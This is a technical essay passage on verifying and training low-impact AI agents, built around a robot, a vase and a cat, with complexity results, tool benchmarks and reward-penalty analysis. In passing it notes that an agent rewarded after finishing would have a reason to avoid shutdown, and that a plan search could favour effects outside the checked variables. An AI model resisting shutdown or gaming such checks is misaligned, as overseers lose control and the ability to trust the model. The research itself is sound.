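The requirement is that whatever risk a visitor can create in the action world, some visitor could have created almost as much without the robot. Although it alternates quantifiers, it can be checked with two ordinary maximisations, as can relative reachability with a single target. The short route scores 0.145 − 0.10 = 0.045 and inaction scores 0. Gerlach and colleagues show that exact equality with this quantifier pattern can also be checked by comparing the ends of two ranges, but it isn't clear whether such shortcuts exist for any number of alternations.

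This version has a serious gap because it misses increases in risk that leave the worst case unchanged. Suppose a robot tidies away the cat's toys, so the visitor can no longer distract the cat and the vase breaks with probability 0.10 in every case. The robot scores 0 because the worst case is no worse than before, even though it has doubled the risk for households with playful visitors.

| Behaviour | Visitors may differ | Same visitor in both worlds | Worst case against worst case |
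|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.095 | 0.0475 | 0.045 |
| Tidying away the toys | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Only the version in the middle column distinguishes the robot that tidies away the toys from the one that does nothing. It is the version to use when people's decisions are few enough to put before the coin toss.

### How the cost grows

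Let *m* be the number of probabilities in the requirement and |M| the size of the model. The algorithm takes time

O(m · poly(2^m · |M|)).

The factor 2^m comes from the record of visited targets. In general the problem is PSPACE-hard, and the algorithm puts it in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Gerlach and colleagues leave the exact complexity open.

The hardness proof starts from a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete, which is to decide whether some scheduler reaches *m* different targets, each with probability 1. Such a scheduler exists exactly when some scheduler makes the *m* probabilities add up to *m*, so an algorithm for relational reachability could decide the problem. Intuitively, the scheduler may need to remember which targets it has already visited, and there are 2^m possible sets of visited targets, or about a million for 20 targets.

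The time is polynomial in three cases, which cover most low-impact requirements that a designer would write:

- The number of different targets is fixed in advance. The factor 2^m is then a constant.
- Every target is absorbing, meaning that the run stays there forever. A run can then reach only one of them, so the record needs at most *m* + 1 values.
- Each probability has its own scheduler. Each combination then has one target, and its model at most doubles in size.

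The vase requirement with σ₁ and σ₂ falls under the third case, and the coin-toss version under the first.

For the requirement with σ₁ and σ₂, memoryless deterministic schedulers are also enough to find any violation. The verifier looks for the highest risk in one world and the lowest in the other, and these schedulers attain both. A proof that covers only visitors without memory therefore covers every visitor. The same holds for the coin-toss version if the model stops when the vase breaks, since the targets are then absorbing.

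For other questions, such as whether two probabilities are equal, the restriction makes checking harder. A designer might ask this if the scheduler is the AI's own policy and the aim is to match the baseline's risk.

| Does some scheduler, or pair of schedulers, make… | All schedulers | Memoryless deterministic only |
|---|---|---|
| two probabilities equal? | polynomial | strongly NP-complete |
| two probabilities equal to within ε? | polynomial | NP-complete |
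| one probability exceed another, with one scheduler for both? | polynomial | in NP |
| one probability exceed another, with a scheduler for each? | polynomial | polynomial |

A violation of the vase requirement belongs in the last row.

Gerlach and colleagues prove the hardness of equality with the Hamiltonian path problem, in which one has to decide whether a route through a network visits every point exactly once. Picture the points as rooms. The proof turns the network into an MDP as follows:

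1. With probability ½ the run enters the first room, and otherwise it enters a separate chain of coin tosses. With *v* rooms in total, the run reaches the end of that chain with probability 1/2^*v*, whatever the scheduler does.
2. In each room, the scheduler either stops, which counts as reaching the goal, or tries to move to a neighbouring room. Each move succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise ends the run in failure.
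3. A memoryless deterministic scheduler always leaves a room the same way. If it ever returned to a room, it would go round in circles and never stop.
4. The run therefore reaches the goal with probability 1/2^*v* exactly when the scheduler makes *v* − 1 moves before stopping, which takes it through every room once.

So the two probabilities are equal for some memoryless deterministic scheduler if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian path. If schedulers may use memory and randomness, the verifier doesn't need to find such a path, because it can again mix two schedulers to make the probabilities equal.

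### Choosing a policy

The same methods can help a designer look for a low-impact policy. The schedulers are then the AI's policies, and the quantifier over them changes from "for all" to "there exists". The policy usually has to meet several conditions, because the AI also has to do its job.

Suppose the robot must deliver a tray before dinner. The short route always gets it there in time, but the long route does so only with probability 0.6. The designer wants the robot to be in time with probability at least 0.8 and to raise the risk to the vase by at most 0.03. If the visitor is assumed to be indifferent, the short route raises the risk by 0.045 and the long route by 0. Neither route alone meets both conditions. A robot that chooses its route by tossing a fair coin meets both, because it is in time with probability 0.8 and raises the risk by only 0.0225.

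Optimising each condition separately would not have found this policy, and neither would optimising their sum. Gerlach and colleagues instead write all the conditions as one system of linear constraints. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times that the AI takes action *a* in state *s*. A run leaves each state as often as it enters it, so for every state *s*

Σₐ y(s, a) = start(s) + Σ y(s′, a′) · p(s | s′, a′),

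where start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. An extra action for ending the run keeps these numbers finite. The probability of reaching each target is a weighted sum of the y values, so every condition on the probabilities is linear too. If the system has a solution, the policy takes each action in proportion to its y value.

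For a fixed number of targets this also takes polynomial time. The exception is conditions that require two probabilities to be *more* than ε apart, which make the problem NP-complete. Either probability in each such condition could be the larger one, and the verifier may have to try every combination. A limit on impact never needs such a condition.

In this search the scheduler makes every open choice in the model. If the visitor's behaviour were also open, the search could return a plan that works only because the visitor helps. Requiring one policy to work against every visitor would make the problem a game between the policy and the visitor, which relational reachability can't express. A practical alternative is to find a policy for one assumed visitor, keep that policy fixed, and then leave the visitor's choices open and run the check for all schedulers.

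### Changes that last

Some disturbances matter only if they last, like the chair that the robot may move as long as it puts it back. Watching a run can't establish that the chair will stay out of place forever, but with a finite world model the verifier can calculate the probability of this:

∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. P_act,σ₁(F G displaced) − P_base,σ₂(F G displaced) ≤ ε.

Here F G means "always, from some time on". Gerlach and colleagues handle such formulas and those about events that recur forever. Every run eventually settles in some part of the model and stays there. Their algorithm finds the parts where a scheduler can keep a run forever and shrinks each to a single state. It then adds an exit to that state for each set of targets that the run can keep revisiting in that part. Taking an exit represents staying in that part forever, so the four-step algorithm can then check whether the run reaches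 certain exits.

With a fixed number of targets, this is again polynomial. In general it is strongly NP-complete, which is probably easier than the PSPACE-hard problem of reaching each target once. A scheduler can visit targets over and over by cycling through them, without remembering which ones it has already seen.

In their test case, several processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens merge when they meet, until only one is left. The usual check is whether the ring reaches a single token with probability 1. It does so even if one faulty process never passes its token on and ends up keeping the last one forever. A check that compares neighbouring processes, requiring them to have equal probabilities of holding a token infinitely often, reveals the fault.

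### How fast the tools are

Both papers compare a prototype with two earlier tools for probabilistic hyperproperties. HyperProb translates a HyperPCTL formula into constraints for the solver Z3, and the number of variables can grow exponentially. HyperPAYNT checks whole groups of schedulers at once and splits any group it can't accept or reject as a whole, so it may also have to examine exponentially many groups. Both earlier tools consider only memoryless deterministic schedulers, and HyperProb allows only one scheduler per formula. The new prototype is built on Storm, an established model checker for MDPs.

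Gerlach and colleagues ran all three on one core of a 1.8 GHz laptop processor with 16 GB of memory and stopped each test after an hour.

| Test | States | Prototype | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 16 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1,184 s |
| Larger maze | 25 | under 1 s | 2,487 s | over 1 hour |
| Fair coin from 20 biased bits | 383 | under 1 s | under 1 s | over 1 hour |
| Key-timing attack, two schedulers | 13,039 | under 1 s | 115 s | not supported |
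| Fair coin from 200 biased bits | 39,803 | 11 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Larger timing attack, two schedulers | 307,175 | 23 s | over 1 hour | not supported |
| Robot and janitor, 100 × 100 | 994,803 | 7 s | over 1 hour | not supported |
| Ring of 20 processes | 1,048,575 | 559 s | not supported | out of memory |
| Robot and janitor, 200 × 200 | 7,979,603 | 53 s | over 1 hour | not supported |

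The robot and janitor example is the closest to a household. The robot follows a fixed route along two sides of a grid, and the model leaves the janitor's moves open. The requirement is that the robot's chance of reaching its destination vary by at most 0.00001, whatever the janitor does. This holds if the janitor starts in the destination corner, but fails if the janitor starts one square away, on the robot's route, because the janitor can then always block the robot. Like the score of 0.05 for inaction in the house example, the test measures how much a person's choices matter within one world.

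On the mazes, the prototype and the older tools solved different problems. The requirement was that, under every scheduler, one starting position give at least as good a chance of reaching the goal as another. The prototype, which allows schedulers with memory, found that this failed in all seven mazes. HyperPAYNT, which considers only memoryless deterministic schedulers, found that it held in four of them. A scheduler with memory can choose badly from the first position and well from the second, so anyone who meant "the same behaviour from both positions" would probably prefer HyperPAYNT's answer. Allowing memory also makes the problem easier, which accounts for part of the prototype's speed on the mazes.

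Restricting schedulers to memoryless deterministic ones doesn't change the answer for the robot and janitor, the coins, or the timing attacks with two schedulers, so that objection does not apply to them. The prototype is still far faster on these problems. But the older tools cover many formulas that the prototype can't handle. For the timing attacks, all the tools checked only one of the many comparisons in the full security requirement.

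The prototype ran out of memory on the 300 × 300 grid, with about 27 million states, and ran out of time on a timing attack with 6.5 million. A password check with fewer than a million states also timed out. In the timing attacks, building the model took nearly all the time. With 1.4 million states, the whole run took 560 seconds, and the check itself took less than one second of that.

Speed also depends on the underlying software. In the 2025 tests, Gerlach and colleagues needed 218 seconds for the coin made from 400 biased bits and 1,358 seconds for 500 bits. A year later, the 400-bit case took 1,761 seconds and the 500-bit case did not finish within an hour. The relevant part of the prototype had not changed, so they attribute the slowdown to the newer version of Storm.

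The prototype approximates the expected rewards with a relative error of at most one in a million and accounts for that error in its results. If a score is too close to the limit, it returns "inconclusive" instead of a wrong answer. The approximation error hardly matters for a limit like 0.05 on the risk to a vase.

The number of states matters much more. A household model with 30 binary variables can have about a billion states, over 100 times as many as the largest model the prototype handled. Avoiding self-composition keeps that number from being squared, but a designer would still have to simplify the model before the check could start.

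## Does the result hold if the world model is coarse, uncertain or only a simulator?

A household model small enough to check leaves things out. It may divide the floor into three zones, give only a range for the cat's probability of breaking the vase, or exist only as a program that produces one run at a time. The version of the requirement the designer chose partly determines whether a result about such a model also holds in the real house.

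### Models that allow too much

Clarkson and Schneider say that one system refines another if its runs are a subset of the other's. Programmers use refinement to turn a specification into a program in small steps, each of which removes some of the runs that the previous step allowed. Abstraction does the opposite and adds runs. For example, a model that doesn't record whether the bedroom door is open must include runs in which the cat leaves the bedroom at night, even if the residents shut the cat in every night. The real household refines this model because its runs are a subset of the model's.

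A trace property proved on the model carries over to the household, because every run of the model satisfies it and every run of the household is also a run of the model. The same reasoning works for pairs of runs, so it covers the all-pairs version of low impact and every other 2-safety requirement. More generally, Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the requirements that are closed under subsets.

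Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is a program that freely chooses to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit has only some of these runs, but it reveals the secret.

The some-match version of low impact can fail in the same way. Suppose the robot knocks the vase over at midnight, when the real cat is shut in the bedroom. The robot passes because the model allows a baseline run in which the cat breaks the vase at midnight, even though no such run is possible in the real house.

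For a some-match result to be reliable, the model must contain every action run that the household could have, but only baseline runs that it really could have. Each real action run then has a real match. Records of days with the robot switched off can supply real baseline runs, though a few hundred days will leave many harmless action runs without a match.

Comparing worst case with worst case has the same weakness. If the model allows a visitor who smashes the vase on purpose, the baseline's worst case is already 1, and no robot can make it worse. Letting visitors differ between the two worlds at least avoids false reassurance, because extra visitors can only raise a robot's score. Relative reachability can also mislead if the model includes options the robot doesn't have, because those options may hide a real loss.

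Even for the all-pairs version, a coarse model loosens the guarantee and can produce false alarms. If the model's thermostat reading is always within 1 degree of the true one, a limit of 2 degrees proved on the model guarantees only 4 degrees in the house, because the model's readings for the two runs may be off in opposite directions. A model with a single "midway" state for both routes allows the robot to hit the vase on the long route, so the check reports a violation that can't happen. The designer then has to split that state into "near the vase" and "away from the vase" and check again.

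Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overestimate them. The most demanding models on their scale are "sound abstractions" of the laws of physics. Let *f* be one step of the detailed system, *g* one step of the coarse model, and *a* the relation that links each detailed state to its coarse descriptions. Leaving probabilities aside, the abstraction is sound if

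(*f*, then *a*) ⊆ (*a*, then *g*).

If the real system takes a step and we describe the result coarsely, the coarse model must be able to reach that same description in one step from the coarse description of the starting state. The coarse model can have extra outcomes but can't lack any. This is what the all-pairs version needs, but it isn't enough for the some-match version, because some of the extra outcomes may be baseline runs that never occur in the real system.

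Dalrymple and colleagues expect that proving soundness down to the level of physics would take immense computation. They suggest building the model in layers, the way scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

### Probabilities known only within a range

Merging states also makes probabilities less precise. If a hungry cat breaks the vase with probability 0.12 and a fed one with probability 0.08, a model that doesn't record whether the cat has eaten can only bound the probability between those two values. An interval Markov chain gives a range like this for each transition.

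Gerlach and colleagues describe how to turn such a chain into an MDP. Each state gets one action for every extreme distribution, meaning a permitted distribution that isn't a mixture of other permitted ones. A scheduler then picks the cat's probabilities just as it picks a visitor's behaviour. The cat needs only two actions, which set the probability to 0.08 or 0.12, but the number of actions can grow exponentially with the number of next states. With 20 next states, each having a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, an extreme distribution gives ten of them 0.06 and the other ten 0.04, so there are 184,756 extreme distributions. The polynomial running times for relational reachability therefore don't carry over to interval chains.

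If the check only needs the largest expected reward, it can avoid the list. In each round of value iteration, it assigns every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability starting with the highest-value state. This requires sorting 20 numbers for each state.

A transition's probability interval can be read in two ways. Under the static reading, the transition has a fixed but unknown probability, and the scheduler must be memoryless. Under the dynamic reading, the probability can change on every visit to the state, and the scheduler may use memory. The methods of Gerlach and colleagues apply to the dynamic reading.

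As with visitors, neither reading makes the cat the same in both worlds, so a scheduler can choose 0.12 in one and 0.08 in the other. On the short route, where the robot breaks an intact vase with probability 0.05, the increase in risk could then be as high as

(1 − 0.88 × 0.95) − 0.08 = 0.084,

and an idle robot scores 0.04. With the same cat in both worlds, the increase is 0.05 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the cat's probability. That is between 0.044 and 0.046, and an idle robot scores 0. A limit of 0.05 therefore accepts the short route only if the two worlds must share a cat.

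The repair that worked for visitors works here too, with the scheduler picking the cat's probability before the coin toss. If that probability matters only once per run, the difference changes linearly with it, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. Checking the ends may not be enough if the same unknown probability applies repeatedly. Suppose the vase breaks in the baseline world if the cat jumps on Monday, and in the action world only if it jumps on both Monday and Tuesday. If the cat jumps with probability *c* each day, the difference is *c* − *c*². When *c* can be anything from 0 to 1, both ends give 0, but *c* = 0.5 gives 0.25.

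### Checking by sampling

Dalrymple and colleagues put a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale of world models. Such a simulator has no list of states, so algorithms that calculate a value for every state can't run on it. One can still use statistical model checking, which *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) describes as drawing random runs and inferring, with a certain confidence, whether a probability lies within a given range. The simulator generates states as it runs, so nobody has to store the whole model.

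However, the people in the model make simulation harder, because their choices are left open. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) points out that a scheduler has to settle every open choice before a simulation can start. A sample therefore covers only one visitor, or a random selection of visitors that may not include the worst.

To get a yes-or-no answer, Wang and colleagues use a sequential test. After each batch of runs, the test compares how likely the results would be if the probability were slightly above the limit and if it were slightly below. It stops once the results are sufficiently more likely under one assumption than the other. They tried it on a program with 100 parallel threads that leaks a secret through its output. The program's model has at least 100! states, a number with 158 digits. The test found the leak in all 100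 trials, using about 650 samples and half a second on average.

The test assumes that the true value lies outside a chosen margin around the limit. With a margin of 0.01, that assumption would be false for the short route, whose value of 0.045 is only 0.005 below a limit of 0.05. A smaller margin requires more samples. For the 100 threads, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the number to about 6,600.

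Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, estimate the size of a difference instead. Their tool, SVHyper, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with known bounds. For an average of values between 0 and 1, it guarantees an error of at most *t*, except with probability δ, after

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2*t*²)

runs. To estimate a difference between two probabilities to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, SVHyper allows each probability an error of 0.005. It also divides the 5% chance of failure between them and reserves half of each share for errors in nested estimates, even though this formula has none. That leaves δ = 0.0125 and requires 101,504 runs for each probability, or 203,008 in total.

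Ahmadian and Torfah applied this to the login procedure of a chat server that takes longer for some secret keys than for others. The estimated probability of finishing within 50 steps differed by 0.173 between two keys, and within 100 steps by 0.248. These two estimates took 10 and 13 seconds. At 150 steps the estimated difference was 0.011, which they also count as breaking a limit of 0.01. But the estimate could be off by up to 0.01, so the true difference could be as small as 0.001, which is within the limit.

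A formula closer to low impact takes each run of a chip, averages how far its power consumption differs from that of other runs with the same public input, and finds the largest such average. If it compared action runs with baseline runs, it would limit the expected deviation of even the worst action run. SVHyper estimates the worst case by fitting a curve to the most extreme values in the sample and extrapolating to their upper end. For a 16-bit register, this took 341 million samples and 23 minutes. The estimate was 21.23 millivolts and the true value 22.0, within the tolerance of 4. The tolerance has to be added to the estimate before comparing it with a limit, because a designer with a limit of 21.5 would have wrongly accepted the chip based on the estimate alone.

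Sampling can also miss violations. MCHyper's exhaustive check of the hardware bus controller had found that the bus reveals information about the address to which data is being sent. SVHyper drew 90,000 samples on the same controller and reported that the bus reveals nothing about the address. Ahmadian and Torfah explain that violations rarer than the chosen tolerance, here 0.05, may go undetected. SVHyper probably missed this one partly because the formula constrains only pairs of runs whose addresses match throughout, and random pairs seldom match. The all-pairs formula for low impact likewise constrains only pairs of runs with the same outside events, so a designer should feed the same events to both simulations instead of waiting for them to coincide.

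### How many runs for the vase?

Suppose a designer has a simulator of the room and wants to estimate the short route's 0.045 increase in risk to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. For each pair of runs, let D be 1 if the vase breaks only in the action run, −1 if it breaks only in the baseline run, and 0 otherwise. The average of D estimates the increase. By the usual normal approximation, the number of pairs needed is

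n ≈ 1.96² · Var(D) / 0.01².

If the runs are independent, their variances add up:

Var(D) = 0.145 × 0.855 + 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.214,

which gives about 8,200 pairs. If the runs share their noise, D is 1 with probability 0.045 and otherwise 0. The variance is then 0.045 × 0.955 ≈ 0.043, and about 1,650 pairs are enough.

| Behaviour and pairing | Variance of D | Pairs for ±0.01 | Pairs for ±0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
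| Short route, independent | 0.214 | 8,200 | 32,900 |
| Short route, shared noise | 0.043 | 1,650 | 6,600 |
| Moving the vase, independent | 0.180 | 6,900 | 27,700 |
| Moving the vase, shared noise | 0.200 | 7,700 | 30,700 |

The last column matters if the limit is 0.05, since an estimate that may be off by 0.01 can't show that 0.045 is below it. Sharing the noise cuts the number of runs needed for the short route by a factor of five but slightly increases it for the move between shelves, where the cat's visits have opposite effects in the two runs. The average of D is the same under any coupling, so a designer whose requirement only compares probabilities can use shared noise to save runs.

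None of these figures depends on the number of states. A household model with a billion states, which is too large for the relational reachability prototype, needs no more runs than the six-state room, although each run may take longer.

The 8,200 independent pairs amount to 16,400 runs, about a twelfth of what SVHyper would need for the same precision. But the guarantee is weaker, because the normal approximation is not exact and the calculation uses variances that the designer would first have to estimate from a trial sample. The Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact alternative that would suit a count of how many shared-noise pairs disagree. Wang and Zarei (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used it for computers that control physical equipment.

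The normal approximation works poorly for rare disasters, because the sample may contain none. When every sample passes, Ahmadian and Torfah instead use a rule that requires ln δ / ln(1 − *p*) passes in a row to conclude with confidence 1 − δ that violations have probability below *p*. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 shared-noise pairs differ in whether a house fire occurs would take 29,956 pairs with no such difference.

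### When the model itself is wrong

More sampling reduces the error in our estimates of the simulator's behavior, but not the difference between the simulator and the house. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most η at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. For η = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is about 0.905.

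A low-impact requirement depends on two predictions, and both can be wrong. If the proof limits the increase in risk to ε, the same reasoning gives

real increase ≤ ε + 2 · (1 − (1 − η)ⁿ).

With the same figures, the second term is 0.19, so a limit of 0.05 means very little. To keep that term below 0.01 over 100 steps, the model can be wrong at most about once in 20,000 steps.

This is the worst case, and errors that affect both worlds alike largely cancel. If the cat really breaks the vase with probability 0.20 instead of 0.10, the total risk on the short route rises from 0.145 to 0.24, but the robot's contribution only changes from 0.045 to 0.04. A comparison with a baseline is therefore more robust to this error than a fixed limit on the risk. But errors about the robot don't cancel. If it really breaks an intact vase with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05, its contribution rises from 0.045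 to 0.135. A model learned mainly from recordings of the house without a robot would predict the cat well and the robot badly, although the comparison depends more on predicting the robot accurately.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that learned models are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, and that powerful AI is likely to create such situations. They favour inferring a probability distribution over many models instead of trusting one. A verifier could then require the limit to hold in models that together have, say, 99% of the probability. Exact inference is usually infeasible, so the 99% would be an approximation. For self-driving cars, they also propose monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. A household robot could do the same, but it would need a better backup than freezing in place while carrying a heavy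 box.

### Variables outside the model

All these results cover only the variables in the model. If the model contains the robot, the cat and the vase but not the carpet, a robot that passes the low-impact check may still ruin the carpet. A sound abstraction of the model doesn't help, because it leaves out the carpet too. To draw any conclusion about unmodelled variables, the designer has to add an assumption that connects them to the modelled ones.

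One candidate assumption is that the AI affects everything else only through the modelled variables. More exactly, given a complete run of the modelled variables, the rest of the world has the same distribution in the action world as in the baseline world. The total variation distance between the two complete worlds then equals the distance between their modelled parts, so a limit on the distance between the modelled parts also applies to the complete worlds. Limiting only the probability of a broken vase doesn't limit the effect on the rest of the world in this way, since the state of the carpet may depend on when the vase breaks and what was in it.

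The assumption is hard to satisfy together with a useful limit. The robot's wheels wear out the carpet, so the modelled variables would have to include where the robot goes. But including this brings the distance close to 1, so the robot would fail. If the designer leaves it out, the distance may be small, but the assumption is false.

Armstrong and Levinstein's plan to track millions or billions of facts relies on a different assumption, that any large effect will disturb at least one of them. This assumption is more believable, especially as the list grows. It is least reliable when the AI's policy comes from a search for plans that pass the check, because that search favours plans whose effects fall outside the list.

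The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale avoids world models by requiring the specification to hold in every possible world. That could work for some specifications, but hardly for low impact. Any action other than doing nothing has enormous consequences in some possible world, so only an idle AI would pass. A low-impact guarantee therefore needs a list of the variables it covers and, if it is meant to extend to others, the assumption that connects them to those on the list.

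## Could a penalty in the reward function do the same job?

Most researchers who work on low impact train agents instead of verifying them. They keep the ordinary reward for the task and subtract a multiple of the deviation from a baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* writes the reward at time *t* as

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ),

where R_spec is the reward that the designer specified, bₜ is the baseline state, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. This fits standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a penalty can teach an agent to avoid many side effects, but it puts a price on deviation where a specification would set a limit.

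### From a limit to a price

The robot in the earlier example has to deliver a tray before dinner. The short route is always in time but adds 0.045 to the risk to the vase, while the long route adds no risk but is in time only with probability 0.6. Suppose the designer gives a reward of *r* for a punctual delivery and uses the added risk as the deviation. The expected reward is then *r* − 0.045λ for the short route and 0.6*r* for the long route, so the robot takes the short route whenever λ is below about 8.9*r*.

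With r = 1 and λ = 10, the robot takes the long route. If the designer doubles r because guests are coming, the robot switches to the short route, even though the vase is as fragile as before. A limit of 0.03 on the added risk would rule out always taking the short route, however much the delivery is worth.

If the deviation measure has a maximum, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any impact. Relative reachability, for example, never exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties over an endless run add up to at most 100λ, so a task worth more than that would outweigh the penalty for losing every option the agent has.

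Tuning λ doesn't solve this. Under the limit of 0.03, the best robot takes the short route two-thirds of the time and is punctual with probability 0.87. If *q* is the fraction of short trips, the penalised reward is

0.6r + q · (0.4r − 0.045λ),

which is a straight line in *q*. The robot therefore takes the short route either always or never, except at λ ≈ 8.9r, where every *q* earns the same. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the price at which the penalised problem and the constrained one have the same solution. In this example, the constrained solution at that price only ties with all the others. The paper also warns that a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to an unsafe one.

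A penalty can also stop deterring the agent once it has been applied. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent driving down a straight road with a pedestrian crossing ahead. After the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving by default. A stepwise baseline that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the collision at the moment it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. From then on, the collision is what would happen by default, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop. A hard limit on the same measure would have a different flaw, because it would forbid the agent to set off. The measure would work better if it predicted the agent's own later actions, including braking, instead of assuming that the agent does nothing after accelerating.

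Vika suggests returning to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the beginning, which gives the agent a reason to brake. To keep the agent from also undoing its task, the designer would reward it in every state where the task remains done, such as by giving it 1 for each step that a rescued vase stays intact. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* objects that a reward high enough to keep the agent from undoing its task may also be high enough to make it ignore other side effects. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

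### What a reward can't express

Dalrymple and colleagues say that reward functions typically can't express hyperproperties, based partly on two papers about the limits of what rewards can express. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the usual kind of reward, which assigns one number to each state and action. A policy's value is then the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

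If expressing a task only means making one chosen policy optimal, these rewards can do it for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for doing what that policy would do and 0 for anything else, but someone who already has the policy has little use for the reward. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one, so the reward also has to separate better policies from worse ones among the rest.

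They prove that, by this standard, one reward can replace several only if it is a weighted sum of them. They also consider the objective of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold. No single reward gives this ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. To apply this to low impact, let the second reward be minus the deviation. The penalty formula is a weighted sum, the only form that could have worked, but it fails too. In the tray example, the designer's ranking rises with *q* up to two-thirds and then falls, while a weighted sum changes linearly with *q* and so can't match it.

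Skalse and Abate also prove a theorem about what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but no single reward does so in all environments unless the dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking. They mention avoiding side effects as a task people would naturally state in modal form. The trace-property version of low impact has the same limitation, because it too fits only one world model.

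A more general kind of reward scores each whole run in any way the designer likes, then averages the scores. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares this with 16 other ways of stating an objective. The paper proves that this kind of reward can't express the aim of giving a run at least some threshold probability, with no preference among probabilities above the threshold. If a run scores higher than the others, the agent always gains by making it more likely. A low-impact limit such as "the vase breaks with probability at most 0.13" has the same form.

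Subramani and colleagues also show that with ordinary rewards, even those with a finite memory, a tiny change in the policy changes its value only slightly. This limit doesn't apply to temporal logic. Suppose a robot that never breaks the vase is changed so that it has a 0.0001 probability of breaking it each day. Over an endless run the vase will almost surely break, so the probability of "the vase never breaks" drops from 1 to 0. But if each day counts for 1% less than the day before, the expected penalty is only about 1% of the penalty for breaking the vase immediately.

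These theorems are all about ranking policies, so connecting them to hyperproperties takes a further step. Low impact is a fairly easy case, because only one of the two runs depends on the policy in training. With a fixed baseline, the expected deviation is an average over action runs, so a score for whole runs can express it, but not the limit on it. A requirement that compares the AI's runs with each other is harder. If a robot takes the short route with probability *q*, two independent runs use the same route with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This is highest at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1 and lowest halfway between, so no average of scores for single runs can rank these policies by that probability.

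Subramani and colleagues prove that a more expressive kind of objective, a function of several expected rewards, can represent any objective that assigns a number to each policy based on how often it makes each transition. In general this takes one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 108 for a room with six states and three actions. They suspect that the most expressive objectives are intractable to optimise. But a single limit on the expected deviation doesn't require that generality. Skalse and Abate note that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise one reward subject to a threshold on another.

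### Adding the baseline to the state

An ordinary reward can penalize deviation from the baseline at every step if the state also records the baseline, as in the pairs (sₜ, s′ₜ) that turned low impact into a trace property. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume a fixed set of states.

This requires a simulator of the baseline, which also has to share the right chance events with the real room. Skalse and Abate say that a method requiring a model of the environment is arguably not reinforcement learning, whose attraction is that agents can learn in unknown environments. That matters less for guaranteed safe AI, which needs a world model anyway. Pairing the states also squares their number, which makes learning harder. And a policy trained on pairs needs s′ₜ as an input, so the robot has to keep simulating the house without itself for as long as it runs.

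Some versions need less computation. In a deterministic world, the baseline state depends only on the starting state and the time, so adding a clock is enough when the start is fixed. For random worlds, Vika suggests drawing a single state from a simulation of inaction and using it as the baseline throughout. Or the designer can apply one penalty at the start, by simulating the agent's policy and inaction for the same random number of steps and comparing where they end up. Simulating the agent's policy requires a complete model of the environment, whereas simulating inaction only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

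If the baseline sample is independent of the real run, the robot again does better by locking the cat out than by staying idle. In this case, locking the cat out lowers its expected penalty by 0.08λ.

Even with the right chance events, the robot still maximizes its average reward. Suppose the state also records whether the deviation has ever exceeded the limit, and the robot earns 1 only if it is punctual and has stayed within the limit. With shared noise, the short route earns 0.955 on average and the long route 0.6, so the robot takes the short route. A designer willing to accept violations in at most 3% of runs would reject that policy. The larger state lets the reward depend on whether a violation occurred, but it doesn't provide a way to cap the probability of one.

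### Training against a formula

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) derives the reward from a hyperproperty, expressed as a HyperLTL formula, instead of relying on a person to write the reward by hand.

1. Replace every "there exists a run" with a function of the "for all" runs that come before it. This is called Skolemization. In "for every number x there is a larger number y", for example, the function could be y = x + 1.
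2. Replace true and false with a number, the robustness, which measures how far the runs are from violating the formula. A condition such as d < c gets the value c − d. "And" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, and "eventually" a maximum.
3. Use the robustness of the runs so far as the reward at each step, and train a policy for every run in the formula with a standard algorithm.

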